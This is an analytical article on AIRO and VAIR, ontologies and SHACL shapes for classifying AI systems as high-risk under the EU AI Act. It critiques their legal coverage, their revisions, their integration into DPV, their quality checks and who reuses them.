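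Removing the two extra purposes would not be enough, because Proctify's subjects also include anyone else in the room, and clause 3(d) allows only students. The domain is also a problem, because the listing gives the VAIR term `vair:Education` itself as the value, whereas `sh:class vair:Education` requires a member of that class. VAIR's terms are meant to work both as classes and as individual values, but this condition works only with the first use. Elsewhere in the thesis, Golpayegani found a similar ambiguity in a language for usage policies and added an operator to deal with it.

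SHACL has a way to require at least one matching value instead of all of them. For the purpose in 3(d), the condition would be:

```
[ sh:path airo:hasPurpose ;
  sh:qualifiedValueShape [ sh:or (
    [ sh:class vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest ]
    [ sh:in ( vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest ) ] ) ] ;
  sh:qualifiedMinCount 1 ]
```

The `sh:in` line accepts the VAIR term itself. If every concept the clause restricts had a condition like this, extra purposes and subjects would not break the test. An empty description would still pass, though, so a separate shape would first have to check that the description is complete.

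These faults are in the listings printed in the 2022 paper and the thesis. The project's GitHub repository has the full set of shapes, and its files may differ from the printed versions.

### The web tool

Most providers will never write RDF triples, so the team built a web form for them, ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?* The user chooses a value for each of the five concepts from lists of VAIR terms. The tool turns the answers into an RDF graph, runs the shapes on it, and returns a result of high-risk or not high-risk with an assessment report. The form is available in a standard and an extended version through ADAPT Centre's *Open Regtech Models and Tools*.

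Requiring exactly one answer per question on the form avoids the errors caused by missing and multiple values, but the provider of a system with three purposes has to fill it in three times.

Golpayegani compared the ADAPT tool with four other classifiers, including the Future of Life Institute's Compliance Checker and a decision tree of 20 questions. All four cover banned practices and products under Annex I, which the ADAPT tool does not. The advantages of the ADAPT tool are that it is free, asks for no personal information and has public source code, so a user who doubts a result can inspect the rule behind it. According to its disclaimer, the result is guidance and not legal advice, and users should rule out a banned practice under Article 5 before they start.

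Golpayegani found that identifying banned practices doesn't require the deployer, but does require four concepts that the high-risk test doesn't use: the data processed, the locality of use, the consequence and the impact. The 2026 paper also mentions shapes for banned practices.

### Uber's identity check and the changing law

In 2022, Golpayegani and colleagues judged Uber's identity check to be high-risk under clause 1(a), on biometric identification, and clause 4(b), on decisions about work-related relationships. Their 2026 paper lists only 4(b) for Uber but still lists both clauses, 5(a) and 6(a), for VioGén.

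The final text of the Act supports dropping 1(a), which covers remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Uber's check was this kind of confirmation. The system falls under 4(b) instead because drivers could lose their contracts after failed checks, although one could argue that this use means confirmation was not the sole purpose.

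A change in the law only partly explains this. The exclusion was added after the 2021 proposal, but clause 1(a) of the proposal already covered only remote identification. The 2022 shape matched any biometric identification, so it was broader than the clause from the start.

Golpayegani's combination for the final clause 1(a) is still too broad. It accepts either remote identification or biometric identification as the capability, in any domain and for any purpose, and omits the clause's exclusion. Someone who enters "biometric identification" as the capability of Uber's system will still get a match for 1(a). Similarly, the combination for clause 5(b), on creditworthiness, omits the Act's exemption for systems that detect financial fraud. SHACL could express both exclusions, but someone would have to write the additional conditions.

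Whether a system matches 4(b) depends on how the provider describes it. The rule requires a purpose such as making decisions on ending contracts, so a company could sincerely enter "checking drivers' identities" and its system would not match. Golpayegani acknowledges that the approach relies on a correct description. This reliance is a serious problem because the provider writes the description and benefits if the system is not classified as high-risk.

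### Exemptions, products and amendments

Even a correct match with Annex III does not settle the question. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is open to systems intended for any of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
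- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers

The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so any system that meets clause 6(e) is high-risk. It probably doesn't cover CVSorter either, since ranking applicants on their skills and experience likely counts as profiling. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and, under the 2024 text, register the system.

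None of the five concepts covers this exemption. Software could compare a system's purpose with the four tasks and check its capability for profiling, but a person would still have to judge whether the risk of harm is significant. A match therefore means only that the system is probably high-risk.

AIRO's own documentation may mislead users who look for the exemption there. As of April 2025, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)* still included two exemptions that are not in the final Act. One, quoted from a draft, covered systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the other covered small providers that assess creditworthiness for their own use.

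The other route to high-risk status, through the product safety laws in Annex I, remains mostly unmodelled. Golpayegani tried the five concepts on the EU's rules for toys and medical devices. Toys could be described by their purpose (use in play) and their subjects (children under 14). But both sets of rules also needed a sixth concept, modality, to record whether the AI system is the product itself or a safety component of it. The second condition of this route is that the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, and for toys, establishing this would take further analysis. Golpayegani called the result inconclusive and said that the other product laws require specialist knowledge.

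The European Commission can change the list in Annex III without passing a new law. To prepare for this, Golpayegani wrote one set of shapes for the Council's 2022 version of the Act and another for the final text. Running the same descriptions against both sets shows which systems a change would add to or remove from the high-risk category.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 law that postponed the duties for Annex III systems, is another reason to review the shapes. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as a set of technical amendments, but the latest version of the Act they list as a basis for their work is from July 2024. The regulation also amends EU laws on machinery and civil aviation, which belong to the product route that the shapes don't cover.

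Article 6 also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Those examples would test the shapes much better than two invented systems for each clause, because the answers would not come from the people who wrote the shapes.

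## How AIRO was revised and who has used it

Golpayegani and the ADAPT team began AIRO in 2021, three years before the AI Act became law, so their main source kept changing while they worked. They list seven texts of the Act that they followed.

| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission's proposal |
| June 2022 | The Council's consolidated text, under the French presidency |
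| November 2022 | The Council's general approach, under the Czech presidency |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament's mandate |
| February 2024 | The provisional agreement between the institutions |
| April 2024 | A corrigendum to the agreed text |
| July 2024 | The final text |

They report that these texts changed few of AIRO's classes and relations and mainly affected the definitions taken from Article 3. Archived copies of the ontology show this for its central class, `AISystem`. Golpayegani and colleagues' version 0.2, from September 2022, defines it as software that pursues "human-defined objectives". Their version 1.0, archived in July 2024, defines it as a "machine-based system" that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers how to produce its outputs. Nobody had to edit a record because the name stayed the same, but a program could meet one definition and fail the other,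 and no query would reveal this.

The roles changed more. In version 0.2, `AIDeveloper` had the Act's definition of a provider, and `AIUser` had the definition that now belongs to the deployer. Version 1.0 has separate classes for provider and deployer, and redefines the two older classes. The 2022 record of VioGén lists the deployer as the `AIUser`, so it is out of date.

The standards behind AIRO also changed. Its first risk terms came from ISO 31000 and ISO Guide 73, a 2009 vocabulary. When ISO 31073 replaced the guide in 2022, the team had to update the cited sources but not the design. They also revised AIRO's AI terms because of ISO/IEC 22989, published the same year. Eight of AIRO's definitions come from ISO 31073 and only five from Article 3 of the Act.

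### The split into AIRO and VAIR

In AIRO's largest revision, Golpayegani and colleagues moved its specific terms into VAIR because they found the growing ontology harder to manage and reuse. The 2022 version had 276 classes and 45 object properties, which link one thing to another. General classes such as `Consequence` were in the same file as specific ones such as `JobApplicant`, `BiasedTrainingDataSet` and `AssessingRiskOfReoffending`. New drafts of the Act and new standards kept introducing specific terms, while the general ones hardly changed.

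AIRO now has 56 classes, 61 object properties and 3 properties for plain values such as dates. Ten of its classes come from existing vocabularies. VAIR has 402 classes, arranged in hierarchies under AIRO's more general classes.

If the Commission added the allocation of childcare places to Annex III, the team would add a purpose to VAIR and write a SHACL shape for the new clause. AIRO and every existing record would stay the same. Keeping AIRO separate also helps people who want only the core. Golpayegani worked with a legal researcher, two technology ethicists and another knowledge engineer on a health version, the Health AI Risk Taxonomy, which extends AIRO with risks found in reported incidents.

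VAIR has terms for 118 purposes and 44 risk sources but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts. A provider can probably find a ready-made term for what its system does, but will often have to invent one for the harm it might cause. VAIR's makers included what they needed for their own tools, especially the test for high-risk systems. Golpayegani checked that VAIR covers the terms in the Annex III rules, but did not assess its completeness for anything else.

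The team also kept purposes that later drafts of the Act dropped. The 2021 proposal listed software that searches large data sets for unknown patterns of crime. The final Annex III doesn't, but *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, the vocabulary's online documentation, still includes `DiscoveringCrimePatterns`. Keeping such terms protects old records that use them, but a purpose in VAIR may not be listed in the Act.

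### Names that no longer match

Golpayegani and colleagues did not formally release a version of AIRO for each new text of the Act. They wanted the first stable release to match the final law, and left the intermediate changes in the project's commit history on GitHub. This saved them from maintaining several versions at once, but a company that adopted AIRO in 2023 had no numbered release that matched the Parliament's text.

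The archived copies also show that the team changed AIRO's namespace, the address that begins every name in the ontology. The full name of the class for AI systems was `w3id.org/AIRO#AISystem` in September 2022 and `w3id.org/airo#AISystem` by July 2024. RDF compares names character by character, so it treats these as two unrelated classes.

This can make the high-risk test fail silently. If CVSorter's record dates from 2022, it puts the program in the first class, but a shape written with the current namespace checks only members of the second. The validator then finds no AI system to check and reports no failure, the same result as for a system that isn't high-risk. In 2025 the capitalised address still opened the current documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, but that redirect doesn't make the validator treat the two classes as the same.

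The owner of an old record can convert it with an update query. Here `old:` stands for the 2022 namespace.

```
DELETE { ?system a old:AISystem }
INSERT { ?system a airo:AISystem }
WHERE  { ?system a old:AISystem }
```

The other names also need updating, but changing only the address in each would introduce errors because some definitions have moved to different names. An old `AIDeveloper` should usually become an `AIProvider`, and an old `AIUser` an `AIDeployer`.

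Files with the same version number can also differ. The copy from July 2024, numbered 1.0, defines a risk as "an uncertain event" and links a control to it with `mitigatesEvent`. The later file, also numbered 1.0, defines a risk as a state of uncertainty and uses `mitigatesRiskConcept`. An inspector who runs a current query on a record from July 2024 would miss its controls and might conclude that the company had none. Other copies differ from July's in smaller ways. Golpayegani and colleagues' June 2024 copy, also numbered 1.0, has two entries for datasets where July's has one, and their September 2024 copy includes terms for measuring data quality that July's lacks. Anyone who keeps records in AIRO should store a copy of the ontology file with those records.

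VAIR's documentation has a similar problem. Its table of addresses has "wwww" instead of "www" for both vocabularies, so names built from the table don't match anything.

### Integration into DPV

Because AIRO depended on a small team of researchers for upkeep, its developers proposed it, along with VAIR, to the W3C community group that maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). Since 2019 this group has developed terms for describing how organisations process personal data, mainly under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The two projects already overlapped, and AIRO borrows six classes from DPV, including `Data` and `LegalBasis`.

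The group agreed to cover AI as a technology and to reorganise DPV into modules called extensions. It created extensions for the AI Act and for AI, and expanded its existing ones on technology and risk. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, this was the first time the group had incorporated a major resource developed elsewhere. A company whose hiring program processes personal data can now use one set of terms to describe its duties under both the AI Act and data protection law. AIRO and VAIR also remain available separately, and their makers recommend them to users who want something smaller and simpler.

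Golpayegani and colleagues count the integration as a review, because the group had to accept each concept and its relevance to the rest of DPV. This check was more demanding than an automated scan, since people experienced in modelling law had to agree to the terms. But it was not fully independent, because Pandit and Golpayegani were among the six people who wrote the paper on DPV's second version. A community group's approval also doesn't make a vocabulary an official W3C standard or a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

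The ADAPT team also built three tools on AIRO. AI Cards summarises a system and its risks in a visual form for people and an RDF form for software. AIUP is a profile for writing use policies, which set out the uses a provider intends or rules out and the conditions that apply. AICat describes AI systems for catalogues such as the EU database of high-risk systems.

### What the quality checks measure

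Golpayegani and colleagues checked AIRO and VAIR for logical contradictions with two reasoners, FaCT++ and HermiT. An ontology that rules out little passes this check easily. A reasoner can flag something that is both a risk and a person only if the ontology declares the two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. The July 2024 copy of AIRO declares no disjoint classes. The reasoners would therefore miss the mistake in the online documentation that classifies an employer's offices as a hardware platform.

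OOPS!, the scanner for common design errors, flagged the missing disjointness statements. The developers replied that some classes can share members, as when one company is both provider and deployer. That justifies letting those two classes overlap, but not omitting disjointness everywhere. OOPS! also flagged missing definitions for borrowed terms and missing inverse properties, such as "is risk of" for `hasRisk`. The developers left out inverses to keep AIRO small. OOPS! was offline when Golpayegani tried to rescan the final versions in September 2024, so the thesis reports results for earlier versions.

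A third program, FOOPS!, measures whether an ontology is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. AIRO and VAIR got full marks. They have permanent addresses and an open licence, and they appear in a public registry of vocabularies. These features matter to anyone who wants to use an ontology, but they don't show whether it represents the AI Act correctly.

For the legal content, the team relied on Golpayegani's discussions with researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre about the Act's documentation requirements and AI Cards. The researchers' comments, which were individual opinions and not the Commission's position, led to small changes in AIRO.

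Golpayegani also surveyed 50 people about AI Cards: 23 students, 18 academics and 9 people from industry, policy and standards. Eighty-six percent of them found the visual card useful or very useful for presenting key information. In the thesis, Golpayegani counts the survey as indirect evidence for the ontologies, but that rating is weak evidence for them because a provider could fill in the same card by hand.

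### Who cites AIRO, and why

For their 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues examined the works that cite AIRO's 2022 paper or the 2023 paper that introduced VAIR. They took the citations from Google Scholar as of July 2026 and removed duplicates, works not in English, works without accessible full text and the first author's self-citations. They sorted the rest by what each work had used. Golpayegani used Anthropic's Claude to help summarise the works and checked its output against the originals. A work can count in more than one row.

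| Reason for the citation | AIRO paper (63 works) | VAIR paper (58 works) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
| Reuse of the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Reuse of the ontology | 22 | 8 |
| Adoption of the development method | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 |
| Planned future use | 3 | 1 |

The paper gives the total as 121 works, but this counts twice the 10 works that cite both papers, so there are 111 distinct works.

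More than half of the works in the AIRO column mention it as related work, and about a third (22) reuse it. That is a marked increase from Golpayegani's August 2024 list, in which only two of the ten works citing AIRO reused any of its content. The 22 include works that imported AIRO as software and works that treated it as a list of concepts to read, so they are not all working systems that run on it. The study also kept works by AIRO's other authors.

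By the study's count, none of the 63 works evaluates AIRO. The two evaluations in the other column are a method for ranking ontologies, including VAIR, and the Nokia Bell Labs study of report templates.

### What others took from it

IBM Research is one of two industry groups that the citation study identifies. IBM publishes a catalogue of AI risks, such as invented facts and attacks through prompts. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes an ontology that links this catalogue to lists from other organisations, so that a firm using one list can find the matching entries in another. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that includes this ontology. The user describes a planned use of AI, and the system estimates the risks and suggests ways to reduce them.

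The March 2025 Atlas paper does not name AIRO in its main text or references, but IBM's code reuses parts of it. IBM's schema identifies its `Risk` class as `airo:Risk` and begins the definition with AIRO's phrase about a state of uncertainty. Software can therefore recognise an IBM risk as an AIRO risk if both use the same namespace. IBM's *ai-risk-ontology* also describes a phase of the AI lifecycle in AIRO's words, and adds classes that AIRO lacks, such as questionnaires. Bagehorn and colleagues say that many enterprise customers have used the Atlas to think about their risks, but those customers used the catalogue and could have done so without AIRO.

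Nokia Bell Labs, the other industry group, mostly adopted the five-concept scheme. According to Golpayegani's thesis, the lab's researchers used the five concepts to describe AI uses in a visual guide to incidents on mobile devices, and in prompts that had language models generate possible uses and their risks. In another paper, the lab put definitions from AIRO and VAIR into prompts for analysing the harms in reported incidents. None of this work requires a knowledge graph, which suggests that the AIRO team's reading of the Act is useful even to people with no interest in RDF.

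Rintamaki and Pandit reused AIRO through DPV in their 2024 ontology for fundamental rights impact assessments. Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to carry out these assessments, which cover who is likely to be affected by a system, what harm they might suffer and how people will oversee it. AIRO's terms for subjects, risks and controls cover much of this. But Pandit is a co-author of AIRO, so this reuse is weak evidence of outside demand. The citation study found only one other work that reused AIRO through DPV, a risk taxonomy from the auditing organisation Eticas.

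The most informative reuse of AIRO is in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, by Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026). They had language models turn three documents, including the AI Act, into knowledge graphs and then use the graphs to answer 42 questions. They compared graphs limited to seven classes and six relations from AIRO with graphs for which the models made up their own labels. A separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

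All five models scored higher with a graph than without one, by 0.17 to 0.55 points. The researchers conclude that the models' own labels matched or beat AIRO's. The model gpt-oss:20b gained 0.46 points with AIRO's labels and 0.55 with its own, while nemotron:30b gained slightly more with AIRO's, 0.20 against 0.17. The models received passages from the original documents only when they had a graph, so some of the improvement may come from the text alone.

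The result counts against using AIRO to organise the text of a law, but AIRO was not designed for that. It describes AI systems and has no class for a legal obligation, while the open scheme allowed labels such as `regulatory_obligation`. Baldwin and Ghanavati also merged impacts into consequences and hazards into risks, which removed distinctions that AIRO's makers consider important. A fairer test would compare the quality of records from providers who describe their own systems in AIRO with that of records from providers who choose their own terms, but nobody in the citation study ran one.

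Neither the 2026 paper nor the thesis names a regulator that uses AIRO or a conformity assessment that used it. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that their paper does not apply AIRO in real-world settings, and point to its reuse by others as complementary evidence. A citation study would probably miss a company that used AIRO in its internal files, which would have no reason to publish a paper about it. Timing also matters, because the duties for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027 and most providers have not yet had to show an authority their documentation.
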